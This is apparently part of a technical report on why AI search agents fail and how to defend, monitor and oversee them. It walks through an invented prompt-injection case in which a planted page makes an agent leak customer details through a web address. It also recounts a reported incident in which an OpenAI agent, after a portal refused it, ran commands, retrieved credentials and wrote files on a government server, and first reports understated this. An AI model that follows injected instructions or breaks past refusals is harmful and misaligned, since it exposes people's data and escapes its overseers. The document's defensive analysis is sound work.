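Giving the agent the decisive passage at the start removed the problem of opening it, but Nemotron often failed to answer. In 19 of 51 runs, it searched until it reached the 20-round limit, then returned no text even after the program removed its tools and asked for an answer. Of its 26 readable answers, 21 were correct. Without a search tool, it had answered 89% correctly from the same passages. Those passages were also in a different part of the prompt, so the tool may not account for the whole drop, but better retrieval alone would not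 repair this agent.

These experiments have wide intervals because each comparison uses about 50 pairs of runs. Halving the width would take about 200 pairs. Pagadala and colleagues also tested only open models. They used other models to select the passages and grade most of the answers, and no independent person checked the selections or the grades. Their fixed public collection lacks the access permissions and conflicting policy versions common in a company's own documents.

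### Errors in the scoring

Scoring programs sometimes mark correct answers wrong because of their formatting. In a side experiment by Pagadala and colleagues, the scoring program marked a small model correct in 154 of 400 responses without a wrong guess in the conversation and in none of 400 with one. The large apparent effect of the wrong guess came from the scoring, since the model had written the correct answer in all 800 responses. In those marked wrong, it had added a source marker, as the prompt had asked, and the program treated the marker as part of the answer. The program for the search experiments similarly rejected answers in bold type.

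Liu and Zhu estimate that formatting causes up to a fifth of the wrong answers in some agents, and that cleaning up the text would recover roughly that share. This estimate is doubtful because they treat a wrong answer as a formatting problem if its text is at least 60% similar to the correct one. By that measure, answering "1986" when the correct answer is "1987" is a formatting problem, since the two are 75% similar, but cleaning up the text would not correct it. A person should read a sample of the answers marked wrong before anyone changes the agent.

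### Which stage fails most often

Two studies published in August differ widely on how often searches fail because the agent never found the evidence. Liu and Zhu found that, for five of their six agents, between 51.6% and 64.1% of failed runs had retrieved no gold document. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, examined 1,243 failed runs from eight open models and attributed only 22.8% to evidence that the agent never looked for. They attributed more (27.2%) to errors in handling candidates, such as settling on one that matched only some of the clues. They conclude that most failures are not retrieval failures.

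The studies differ mainly in what they count. Liu and Zhu record what was missing when the run ended, while Liang and colleagues record the earliest decision that led to the failure. In the Copper Kite run, the agent never retrieved the Pebble Pony certificate, so Liu and Zhu would count this as a retrieval failure, but Liang and colleagues would probably blame the choice of toy. Their data also contain a figure closer to Liu and Zhu's, since the correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in only 25% of failures. Some of the other failed runs may have retrieved the answer in different words, but many probably never retrieved it.

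The earliest decision is usually the better one for an owner to fix. A new retriever would not have fixed the Copper Kite run, because every later query named the wrong toy. But the decisive error can also come late. Liang and colleagues placed 45.9% of such errors in the last third of the run, compared with the 33% expected from an even spread. They had kept only failures whose cause they could identify from the trajectory, which may have affected that share.

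Runs that end without an answer need a separate count. In Liu and Zhu's tests, 38% of Tongyi DeepResearch's runs ended this way, nearly always because the agent had filled its context. These runs made up about 315 of its 397 failures. Going by their percentages, about 120 of the 315 had retrieved a gold document, so a larger context or a better stopping rule might have let some of them succeed. The other 195 or so needed better searching as well. Lists of search results took up 85% of this agent's context, so trimming old results would free far more room than opening fewer pages.

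### Doctor-RAG: a different repair for each error

Once an owner knows where runs fail, a program can try to repair them. Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, published in April, describe one that takes a failed trajectory, finds the first bad step and redoes only what follows. A model applies these tests in order:

1. It compares the agent's answer with the correct one. If they state the same fact in different words, such as "27" and "27 years old", this is a format error. The repair rewrites the answer and changes nothing else.
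2. If the answer is really wrong, the model checks whether the retrieved text contained enough to answer the question. If it did, this is a reasoning error, and the model looks for the first reasoning step that went wrong. The repair keeps everything before that step, adds all the retrieved documents and reasons again without searching.
3. If the evidence was insufficient, the model checks each query. A valid query is specific, asks for something relevant, and uses only names from the question or from retrieved text. If a valid query failed to bring back the evidence, this is a retriever error. The repair rewrites each failed query in at least three ways, asks for more results and answers from the new documents.
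4. If no query was valid, this is a search error, which the model places at the first bad query. The repair keeps what came before, lists the facts needed, marks each as supported or missing, and searches only for the missing ones.

The check on names in step 3 catches queries about things the agent made up. It would miss the error in the Copper Kite run because the name "Copper Kite" came from a real recall notice. If the model attributed the failure to the retriever, the repair would reword the query and find Laboratory C again. If it correctly attributed the failure to the search, the repair would cut the run at the first query about the Copper Kite but keep the earlier step in which the agent chose the wrong notice. The new plan might then mark the toy's name as "supported", and its instructions forbid searching again for a supported fact.

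Jiao and colleagues tested Doctor-RAG on failed runs from three agents, each with two 8-billion-parameter models, on three sets of multi-step questions. They compared it with three other methods: a rerun, which starts over; step-wise retry, which checks the reasoning one step at a time and builds on the steps that pass; and RAG-Critic, an earlier system that identifies a broad type of error and makes a new plan. The table gives the percentage of failed runs that each method turned into an exactly matching answer.

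| Model and agent | Rerun | Step-wise retry | RAG-Critic | Doctor-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ReAct | 12.2 | 8.1 | 13.9 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-o1 | 9.8 | 7.3 | 9.9 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 | 16.6 | 7.4 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ReAct | 9.6 | 8.4 | 5.3 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Search-o1 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Search-R1 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 12.4 |

Doctor-RAG had the highest rate in all six settings and took between a quarter and three fifths as long as a rerun. Step-wise retry did worse than rerunning in every setting. Small models are poor at checking their own steps, so step-wise retry probably kept some of the mistakes it was supposed to remove.

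However, the comparison favours Doctor-RAG because its diagnosis model is given the correct answer, even during the test. The model passes on only the type and location of the error, but a rerun gets neither. The format repair also produces at least ten versions of the answer, and Jiao and colleagues count it as a success if any version matches the correct one. Format errors made up 12% of the failures they analysed by type but about a quarter of the successful repairs. Without format errors, the overall repair rate falls from about 20% to 17%.

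It is also unclear how much the exact diagnosis matters. The diagnosis model agreed 81.3% of the time with the larger model that had produced its training labels. Jiao and colleagues repeated the repair with the larger model's label for the 587 runs on which the two disagreed, and the repair rate rose from 17.2% to 19.8%. But elsewhere they report a rate of 10.5%, rather than 17.2%, for what appear to be the same runs with the same wrong labels. This unexplained difference of 6.7 percentage points is larger than the 2.6-point gain from correcting the labels.

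### Resuming a run or starting again

Liang and colleagues tested a similar repair without revealing the correct answer, although their program had the information that each run had failed. GPT-5.5 examines the trajectory in three separate passes: as a whole, backwards from any condition in the question that the evidence does not support, and forwards from a plan of what the question requires. A further call compares the three reports with the trajectory and chooses the critical step and its cause. A final call writes instructions for continuing.

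On the 1,243 failed runs, this method found an acceptable step 58.7% of the time. It got the step, the cause and the repair all correct in 32.3% of runs, compared with 26.6% for a single prompt to the same model. Only one person labelled each run, so it is unknown how often two experts would have agreed.

Liang and colleagues then tried the repairs on questions from *LiveBrowseComp*. They cut each failed run at the step the program had identified, added the program's instructions and let the agent continue.

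| What the agent received | Kimi-K2.6: failures corrected (of 213) | Quest-35B: failures corrected (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| A new start, no guidance | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| Same cut, told only to reconsider its approach | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| Cut and instructions from a single prompt | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| Cut and instructions from SearchAuditor | 17.4% | 10.3% |

When Kimi-K2.6 resumed a failed run with vague or poor guidance, it corrected fewer failures than when it started again. Step-wise retry also corrected fewer failures than starting again in Jiao and colleagues' tests. A resumed agent still has the text that misled it. Builders should therefore compare any repair method with a plain rerun, and reuse part of a failed run only if the diagnosis is good enough to outweigh the effect of keeping that text.

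These results all come from runs already known to be wrong, but in deployment no one knows in advance which runs are wrong. Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. A repair method that corrects 20% of wrong answers would fix 60 of the other 300. If it also turned 10% of the right answers into wrong ones, it would spoil 70, leaving users worse off. If a checker first flagged 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, the same repair would fix 48 and spoil 7. The spoiling and flagging rates are invented, because neither paper ran its repair on correct answers. A builder needs to measure these rates before turning on automatic repair.

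### A procedure for finding the fault

When a search fails on a test question with a known answer, the owner can find the fault without a special diagnosis model. This procedure builds on one that Pagadala and colleagues propose.

1. Read the final answer to confirm that it is wrong, then run the question several more times with the same settings. A fault that appears only once is hard to test.
2. Check how the run ended. If it returned no answer, record that separately, but continue with the next steps, because the agent may also have missed the evidence.
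3. Find the supporting passage by hand and confirm that the user has permission to see it. Then look for its document in the agent's search results. If it isn't there, search for it with the document's own key terms. If the retriever now returns it, the agent's queries were at fault, and if not, the retriever or index was.
4. Place the document first in the results and run the question again. If the answer is now right, improve the ranking.
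5. Put the passage itself into the context. If this works and step 4 did not, the agent isn't opening the right pages, or the program is cutting the passage out of them.
6. If the answer is still wrong or missing, supply the same passage without a search tool, once with the earlier wrong answer in the conversation and once without. An error only when the earlier answer is present means that the model is repeating itself. An error in both cases means that it can't use the evidence. If both answers are right, the search loop is the problem, and a stopping rule may help.

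The owner should run this test on a few dozen failures before choosing a repair, because one failure may not be typical. Everything except the stage under test has to stay the same, including the version of the index, the permissions, the model's settings and the program that reads the answer. Finally, the owner should test the whole repaired system on questions it used to get right as well as those it got wrong, to check that it gives more right answers in total.

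### What the log must contain

The procedure needs a trajectory log with enough detail to place each failure and repeat the run.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation, including earlier answers | Finding repeated mistakes |
| Every query, with the ranked document identifiers and previews it returned | Separating "not found" from "not opened" |
| The version of each page the agent opened, and any error | Checking what the page contained at the time |
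| The exact passages placed in the context, and when the program shortened or removed them | Separating "not opened" from "not used" |
| Why the run ended: answer, abstention, step limit, token limit or tool error | Finding runs that could not finish |
| The raw final text and the answer that the program extracted | Finding scoring errors |
| Model version, settings, tools, index version and user permissions | Repeating the run |

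Many logs record only that the agent opened a document, but the program may have cut out the relevant part. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), a study of how to oversee long-running agents, found this problem in the evidence given to the checking model. In two groups of tests, 10% to 24% of failures occurred because the system selected the right file but left out the relevant content.

Configuration files and system logs are also easy to overlook. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), a model that diagnosed failed runs usually read the trajectory first and reached these files only in later rounds. By the fourth round, it had covered 98.5% of the relevant evidence when it kept looking for unread files, compared with 75.6% when it simply continued. Its diagnoses improved as it covered more evidence.

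Liang and colleagues studied only models that show their reasoning, which many commercial models hide. Seeing the reasoning helps explain why an agent ignored a passage, but an owner can tell which of the four stages failed without it.

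## Limiting what the agent can reach and what retrieved text can do

The faults described so far can occur even when every page is honest and the agent is entitled to read it. On the open web, an agent can't count on either. This creates three dangers, which need different defences:

- Retrieved text can be false. Its author may have planted it or simply made a mistake, and the agent repeats it to the user.
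- Retrieved text can contain instructions that the model follows as if the user had given them. This is indirect prompt injection, and it can misuse any tool the agent has.
- The agent can open something it has no right to open. This requires no hostile text, only an agent that keeps trying after a system has refused it access.

### How exposure grows with the number of pages

A company that runs a fixed pipeline over its own documents can inspect the collection in advance and remove bad pages. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a search agent, which receives whatever a search engine ranks highly at that moment. An agent that searches repeatedly and chooses what to open also tends to read more pages.

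Suppose that a fraction *h* of pages are hostile, and that each page the agent reads is an independent draw. The chance that *n* pages include at least one hostile page is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

If *h* is 0.5%, an invented figure, the chance is 2.5% for five pages and 18% for forty. GPT-5 received about 110 results per question on BrowseComp-Plus. If those had all been different pages from a web with the same *h*, the chance would have been 42%.

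Pages that are merely unreliable are more common. Dong and colleagues sampled 8,933 top-ranked results for queries like those of real users, and 380 (4.3%) came from content farms (sites that mass-produce shallow articles to carry advertising) or similarly dubious sites. At that rate, a set of five results would include at least one such page 20% of the time, and a set of forty would include one 83% of the time.

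Hostile pages probably cluster around certain subjects. If all of them concerned 5% of topics, 10% of the pages on those topics would be hostile. An agent that read forty pages on one of those topics would have a 98.5% chance of meeting at least one hostile page, while an agent working on any other topic would meet none. Averaged over all topics, the chance would be about 5%, so a test on randomly chosen questions could mislead someone whose subject attracts fraud into thinking the system is safe.

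The agent's own queries can also lead it from one bad page to the next. If a planted page names a product that doesn't exist, the agent's next query will contain that name, and the same author may have written every page the query returns. In that case, an agent that looks for a second source will find one that isn't independent of the first.

### Tests with planted pages

Dong and colleagues describe a developer who used code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page. The code exposed his private key, and he lost about $2,500. They also asked an agent 1,000 health questions with and without search. Its yes-or-no answer changed on 46, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment, although some answers might also have changed on a rerun.

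For a more systematic test, they built 300 cases, 60 for each of five dangers: advertising, bias, harmful output, misinformation and injected instructions. Each case works as follows:

1. A user asks an ordinary question.
2. On the agent's first search, a program adds one fake page, written by GPT-4.1-mini, to the end of five genuine results. The page concerns events after the model's training, so the model can't check it from memory. Later searches return only genuine results.
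3. The agent answers, and GPT-4.1-mini uses a checklist to judge whether the answer contains the intended harm. People agreed with these judgements more than 95% of the time.

Dong and colleagues ran every case three times on each system. The table shows how often the fake page succeeded when GPT-4.1-mini was also the model under test.

| System | Misinformation | Injected instructions | All five dangers |
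|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline, one search in the user's own words | 96.7% | 88.9% | 90.5% |
| Agent with up to three searches | 90.6% | 79.4% | 77.8% |
| Deep research system | 77.2% | 9.4% | 57.4% |

The deep research system resisted most of the injected instructions but repeated most of the misinformation. False facts are harder to spot because they look like any other fact, whereas instructions look out of place on a web page. GPT-5 showed the same pattern when it controlled its own searches, following none of the injected instructions but remaining vulnerable to other dangers.

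The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, again controlling its own searches, had the lowest overall rate that Dong and colleagues highlight, 4.6%, compared with 77.8% for GPT-4.1-mini. If *s* is the chance that a hostile page succeeds once the agent has read it, the chance of harm in a run of *n* pages is 1 − (1 − *hs*)ⁿ. With forty pages and *h* = 0.5%, about 144 runs in 1,000 would end in harm at GPT-4.1-mini's rate and about 9 at Claude's.

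These success rates apply only to an agent that has already encountered a bad page of the kind tested. Dong and colleagues left out weaker fakes by keeping only cases whose fake page misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, but they did not ask for persuasive pages. Success rates were higher when they selected cases that misled the stronger GPT-5-mini. The main tests date from September and November 2025, and newer models may do better.

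More searching seemed to protect the agent from the fake page. When Dong and colleagues forced the GPT-4.1-mini agent to make exactly three searches, the fake page succeeded 49.9% of the time, and with nine searches this fell to 36.7%. When the agent could choose how many searches to make, the rate stayed near 74% whatever the limit, because the agent often stopped after too few. This simple agent was safer than the deep research system when both made the same number of searches, so the deep research system's advantage in the table came largely from searching more.

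However, the fake page appeared only in the first search, so all later searches returned genuine pages. On the real web, later searches can also return more hostile pages. The experiment therefore supports checking a claim against other sources, but it can't show that an agent is safer overall when it reads more.

Users are unlikely to notice the difference. A model rated how helpful the answers seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. Answers from agents that controlled their own searches averaged 92.2 with the fake page and 91.4 without it.

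### How private data can leave

False information in a retrieved page can harm a user only through the agent's answer, but an instruction in the page can also make the agent act. This is worse if the agent has access to private data. The model receives the user's request and the text of every page in the same context, and relies only on its training to determine which text to obey.

In this invented example, a toy shop employee asks which laboratory tested the Pebble Pony and whether any customers have complained about it. The agent can search the shop's mailbox and the web.

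1. The agent reads the complaints, so customers' names and addresses enter its context.
2. It searches the web for the test certificate and opens a page whose author has added instructions for AI agents.
3. The model follows those instructions and asks for another page, at a web address that contains a customer's details.
4. The program sends the request, and the owner of that site reads the details in the server's log.

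The agent needed no tool for sending messages, because requesting a page sends its full address to the site, including any data in it. A search query also sends its words to the search company, so an agent can leak a customer's name without an attacker if it puts the name in a query because it seems useful. The final answer can leak data too. If it includes an image stored on an outside site, the user's chat program may request the image automatically and send that site whatever the image's address contains.

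A prompt injection attack can leak private data only if the context contains that data and text from an outsider, and the agent has a way to send a request out. Removing any one of these prevents the leak, even if the model would have followed the injected instruction.

That is safer than relying on the model to refuse. GPT-5's score of zero came from 60 cases. A model that fails just under 5% of such cases will pass 60 in a row about one time in 20. An attacker can also publish many pages and needs only one to work.

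### The Medicare portal breach

An agent can also cause harm without reading any hostile text. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its models' unauthorised access to Australian government websites in June. The most serious case involved an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release and which lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), OpenAI had given the model the ordinary research task of finding government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

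Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that publishes aggregate figures from the national health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent broke in after the portal refused it certain information.

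The agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records, and Australian officials said that the portal is separate from the systems that hold personal claims.

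The documents and the prime minister's announcement give these dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. in Canberra (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaches the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff first see the email |
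| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw exists |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the breach |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York |

OpenAI took 54 days to identify the breach, during a review it began after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. It then took 29 more days to tell the agency. The government's systems had not detected the breach either, and Albanese said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

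The first reports also understated what happened. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in its statement at the end of the month it listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. Marles described the agents' visits to three other government sites as normal use of public information. OpenAI later disclosed that at one of them, the Victorian Department of Health, its agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. OpenAI considers it unclear how much of that information should have been accessible.

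The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the breach accidental and "not super sophisticated" at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. The agent was looking for an answer and treated a refusal as an obstacle. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a web page instructed it to break in. Training that rewards only the final answer, as Search-R1's does, could encourage agents to get around refusals, because a right answer earns the same reward whether it comes from a published table or from a file the agent had no right to open.

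It often helps for an agent to try another approach after a failed search, but it should stop trying to access a system that has refused it. The program can enforce this by blocking further requests to a site that has returned a refusal, while still letting the agent look for a published copy elsewhere. Some sites refuse all automated readers, so under this rule the agent will miss some pages that a person could read freely. If no published copy exists, the agent should tell the user that the figure is not publicly available.

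### Defences and their costs

No defence in this table deals with all three dangers.

| Defence | False text | Injected instructions | Overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for suspicious pages | Removes some | Removes some | No effect |
| The user's own permissions | No effect | Limits what can leak | Prevents it within the company's files |
| List of allowed sources | Less of it | Fewer of them | Limits which sites are at risk |
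| Read-only tools | No effect | Prevents direct changes but not leaks | Prevents some of it |
| Separate agents for private data and the web | No effect | Prevents most leaks | Keeps the web agent out of private files |
| Plan fixed before reading | Steps stay the same, but facts may be false | Prevents new actions | Prevents improvised steps |

Filtering is the easiest defense to add to an existing system. Dong and colleagues compared it with a prompt warning about unreliable websites, which had little effect. When GPT-4.1-mini checked the search results first, fake pages succeeded about half as often, although the check caught only 44.2% of them. The same model often failed to act on signs that a page was fake when answering the question, so a separate check is worth the extra model calls.

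At that catch rate, an agent that reads forty pages would still have an 11% chance of reading a hostile one, down from 18% without the filter. That is more than four times the risk for an agent that reads five unfiltered pages. A filter also removes good pages. If it blocked 2% of them, another invented figure, it would remove 22 of the 50 hostile pages and 199 good ones from a set of 10,000.

The filter would probably catch a smaller share of a determined attacker's pages. Most of the pages it caught were easy to recognize as attacks, and Dong and colleagues had not asked for disguised ones. An attacker who can test a page against a similar filter can keep rewording it until it passes.

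#### Permissions, sources and tools

Many builders of company agents find it easiest to give the agent one account that can read everything. An employee who asks about bonuses could then receive figures from a salary file they are not allowed to open. If the agent instead searches with the employee's permissions, the retriever never returns that file.

The retriever has to apply those permissions before it ranks documents. Suppose an employee is allowed to read 10% of the collection, and permission is unrelated to relevance. If the program takes the top five results and then deletes the forbidden ones, nothing remains 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Filtering first avoids this, but it requires the index to store a current list of who is allowed to read each document. If the list is out of date, someone who has left a project may still receive its files.

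In the toy-shop example, user permissions keep the attacker from reaching anything the employee couldn't read. They don't prevent the leak, because the employee was entitled to read the complaints.

A list of allowed websites keeps an agent away from some hostile pages but also from some useful ones. It suits a system that answers questions from medical guidelines or company records better than one that has to find obscure facts, because nobody can list the right sites for those in advance. A listed site can also contain text written by strangers. Most lists for a programming assistant would include GitHub, which hosted the code behind the $2,500 loss. In the Medicare case, a list of official statistics sites would probably have included the portal.

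An agent with only read-only tools can't send email, change files or submit forms, so an injected instruction can't make it do those things directly. However, a person then has to complete any task that requires those actions. On the web, a request meant only to read data may still write it, depending on how the server handles the request. The agent in the Medicare case wrote files through a page meant for reading statistics.

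A stricter tool opens only addresses that came from search results or from links on pages the agent has already opened. The model then can't compose an address that contains a customer's details or a command for a server. An attacker could still put several links on a page and learn something from which one the agent opens, but this reveals much less than free text. The model still writes the search queries, so the tool needs to check those too. The main drawback is that the agent can no longer use many interactive databases, because their addresses have to include details such as the year or region. A builder can restore access to an important database by adding a tool with fixed fields for those values.

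#### Separating private data from untrusted text

The toy-shop question doesn't need private data and web pages in the same context. One agent can search the web for the laboratory without access to the mailbox, while a second searches the mailbox without access to the web. A program then combines their answers.

The information that passes between the agents also needs limits. A free-text summary from the web agent can include the hostile instruction, so the program should accept only the information it requested, such as a laboratory's name that appears in an official register. The request to the web agent should come from the user's question, not from the mailbox's contents. The chat program should also display outside links as plain text and load no outside images, so the final answer can't carry data out.

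This separation is easy to maintain when the two parts of a question are independent, but harder when they depend on each other. For example, a complaint may mention a model number that the web agent needs for its search. The program then has to pass on the model number but withhold the customer's name, and someone has to write a rule for each such field.

A simpler version uses one agent, which does all its web searching before the program turns off the web tools and opens the mailbox. A hostile instruction may still be in the context and distort the answer, but the agent no longer has a tool that can send the complaints out. This works for the toy-shop question, but not when the agent has to read the mailbox to know what to look up.

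#### Fixing the plan before the agent reads

A builder can go further and keep retrieved text from choosing any action at all. For the original toy-recall question, such a system would work like this:

1. A planning model sees only the user's question. It writes a list of steps: search for the recall, extract the toy's name, search for that toy's test certificate, extract the laboratory, answer.
2. An ordinary program carries out the steps in that order.
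3. Whenever a step needs a fact from a page, a second model reads the page and returns only that fact. This model has no tools.
4. The program checks the form of the fact and puts it into the next query.

A hostile page can make the second model return the wrong toy, but it can't add a step that opens the mailbox or contacts another site. The program can also label each fact with its source and keep anything from a private file out of web queries.

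This design can use fewer tokens than an ordinary agent. In the earlier example, the agent read 590,000 tokens over 20 calls. Suppose a second model instead reads each 3,000-token page only once, with 500 tokens of instructions, and returns 50 tokens. Even if the planning model still makes 20 calls, the two models read about 100,000 tokens in total.

This makes the agent less flexible, because the planning model never sees the pages. In the Copper Kite run, the only sign of the mistake was the notice's original date, which a second model would leave out if the plan asked only for the toy's name. The planning model also has to write all the steps in advance, which is possible for the Copper Kite question but rarely for a BrowseComp question.

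One compromise lets the planning model revise its plan after learning only whether a step succeeded, failed or found several candidates. Another requires a person to approve any step outside the plan. When a question needs open-ended searching, the simplest safe choice is to give the agent only web tools, run it in an environment without private files or passwords, and block further requests to any site that refuses it access.

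## Monitoring the agent and placing human decisions

Limits on access don't prevent every failure. An agent with only web tools can still research the wrong toy, and a filter can let a hostile page through, so the people who run the system have to notice failures while it is in use. They can use a monitor, which is a program or model that reads trajectories during or after the run and raises alerts. They can also add approval gates, where the agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts.

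### Setting up a monitor

Suppose a toy retailer gives its staff an agent that can search the web, a safety register and customer complaints. The retailer could set up its monitoring in this order.

1. Decide which outcomes matter. The retailer might choose three: a customer's details leave the company, the agent gets into a system that refused it, or a shop keeps selling a dangerous toy because of a wrong answer. A clumsy sentence is not worth an alert.
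2. Choose signals for each outcome. No program can tell from a trajectory what a shop will sell, but it can detect that an answer about a recall cites no recall notice.
3. Set the alerts. For each signal, decide whether the program stops the run, queues it for review or only counts it, and how soon someone must look.
4. Assign people. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart is not enough. It asks for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happened.
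5. Plant errors in test runs and count how many the monitor and the reviewers catch.

Rules can check some signals, while others need a model's judgement.

| Signal | Checked by | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Request to a site outside the allowed list, or to one that has refused the agent | Rule | Misuse of an allowed site |
| Customer's name or address in an outgoing request | Rule | Details that the agent has reworded |
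| Budget of steps, tokens or money exhausted | Rule | A cheap run with a wrong answer |
| Repeated queries, or searches with no new documents | Rule | Varied searches about the wrong thing |
| Conclusion that the retrieved text doesn't support | Model | Faithful use of a false or irrelevant page |
| Drift from the user's request | Model | A misunderstanding that the monitor shares |

A rule costs almost nothing to run and can check every action before the agent takes it. A model costs more because it has to read the trajectory. In the earlier 20-call example with caching, having the agent's own model read the full trajectory once would add nearly half to the cost of the agent's input. Using a cheaper model, or reading only the runs that a rule has flagged, would reduce that cost.

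Developers, including OpenAI in its *Safety overview* (2026), report limits to what a monitor can learn from a model's written reasoning. The monitor should therefore also read the agent's queries, the pages it opened and its answer.

Planted errors should resemble real ones, and the test runs should look like ordinary ones so that reviewers don't give them special attention. The retailer could put a misleading notice like the Copper Kite's into a test collection, add an invented customer's address to an outgoing query, or attach a genuine citation to a claim it doesn't support. For each planted error, the retailer should record whether an alert fired, whether the reviewer recognised the problem and how long that took. Speed matters because serious incidents can go unnoticed for weeks, as the Medicare access did for 54 days.

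If the monitor catches 90 of 100 planted errors, its detection rate for errors of that kind is 90%, with a standard error of three percentage points. The rate may be much lower for errors that nobody thought to plant.

### The alert load

Suppose the agent makes 10,000 runs a day and 1% of them go seriously wrong. The monitor detects 90% of the bad runs and raises a false alarm on 5% of the good ones. It will flag 90 of the 100 bad runs, miss the other 10, and flag 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only about 15% of these 585 alerts are real. At six minutes each, reviewing them takes 58.5 hours, a full day's work for about eight people.

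Six minutes per alert may be too optimistic. A reviewer can recognise a leaked address in seconds, but may have to read several pages to judge a conclusion. *Insights Generator* (2026), which tests automated diagnosis across many agent runs, reports that experts needed about two hours per session to read trajectories and grade the program's findings. Each session covered more than one trajectory, so two hours isn't the time per run. If each alert took 15 minutes, the retailer would need 146 hours of review a day.

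Most of the review work comes from good runs, because there are 99 of them for every bad one. The table shows the effect of changing the monitor.

| Monitor | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Bad runs missed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 585 | 15% | 10 | 58.5 |
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 189 | 48% | 10 | 18.9 |
| 70% detection, 1% false alarms | 169 | 41% | 30 | 16.9 |
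| As in the first row, then a second check that keeps 90% of real alerts and 10% of false ones | 131 | 62% | 19 | 13.1 |

Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% removes about two thirds of the alerts. Detecting every bad run would add only ten alerts. The two-stage monitor needs the least review, but it misses nine more bad runs than the monitor in the first row. It also depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first.

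A monitor's alerts are also less likely to be real when the agent fails less often. If only 0.1% of runs went seriously wrong, the original monitor would still raise about 509 alerts a day, and fewer than 2% would be real.

If the retailer has time for only 200 of the 585 alerts and picks them at random, its reviewers will see about 31 of the 100 bad runs. They should start with the alerts that could involve the most harm, reviewing a possible leak before a weak citation, for example. They also need to read some runs that raised no alert, since the monitor may be missing an entire kind of failure. The 9,415 unflagged runs contain only ten bad ones, so reading 50 a day would take five hours daily and turn up one bad run about every 19 days. Reviewers can measure the detection rate much faster by planting errors, but random samples can reveal failures nobody expected.

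Automatic stopping has a different drawback. If every alert ended the run, the program would stop 5.5 good runs for each bad one. That is worthwhile only if letting a bad run continue does more than 5.5 times as much harm as stopping a good one. Leaking customer data would easily do that much harm, but giving a slightly incomplete answer would not.

The program can safely stop a run when a clear rule detects a serious event, such as another request to a site that has refused access. When a model flags that the agent may have drifted from the request, it is usually better to let the run finish and hold the answer for review. A monitor that reads only finished trajectories can hold back an answer, but it can't recall data that the agent has already sent.

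### How well monitors work in practice

Anthropic has published error rates for a monitor in Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a language model acts as a classifier instead, labeling each action as safe or unsafe.

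The classifier works in two stages. According to Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, a fast filter wrongly flags about 8.5% of harmless actions because it is set to err towards blocking. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that, by Anthropic's figures, the full system wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of real "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted.

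These rates are per action, so a builder can't compare them directly with the 5% per run in the example. If the errors were independent, a run of 40 harmless actions would have a 15% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the agent can continue after a false alarm, and that if it keeps trying blocked actions, the program eventually asks the user. The article also warns that the classifier may miss a risky action when the user's intention is unclear or when it has too little information about the system the agent is working in.

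Both problems also affect search agents, whose worst errors may be harder to detect. A command that deletes files looks dangerous on its own, but each action in the Copper Kite run looked normal. Liang and colleagues' program often could not find the decisive step, even in searches known to have failed. A monitor for a search agent may therefore not match the classifier's 83% detection rate.

Monitoring every run is possible. OpenAI checks all tool-using activity in its external deployment of GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour, though it says this takes significant computing power.

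### Which actions need a person's decision

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, however capable it is. For a search agent, the choice should depend on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could undo it.

| Action | Possible harm | Can someone undo it? | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
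| Reading public pages | Wasted time, or false text in the context | Usually, by starting again | None for each page; review a sample of runs |
| Reading private records | The agent or user receives more than the task needs | Not fully, though the data may still be inside the company | Set permissions in advance; approve unusual or bulk access |
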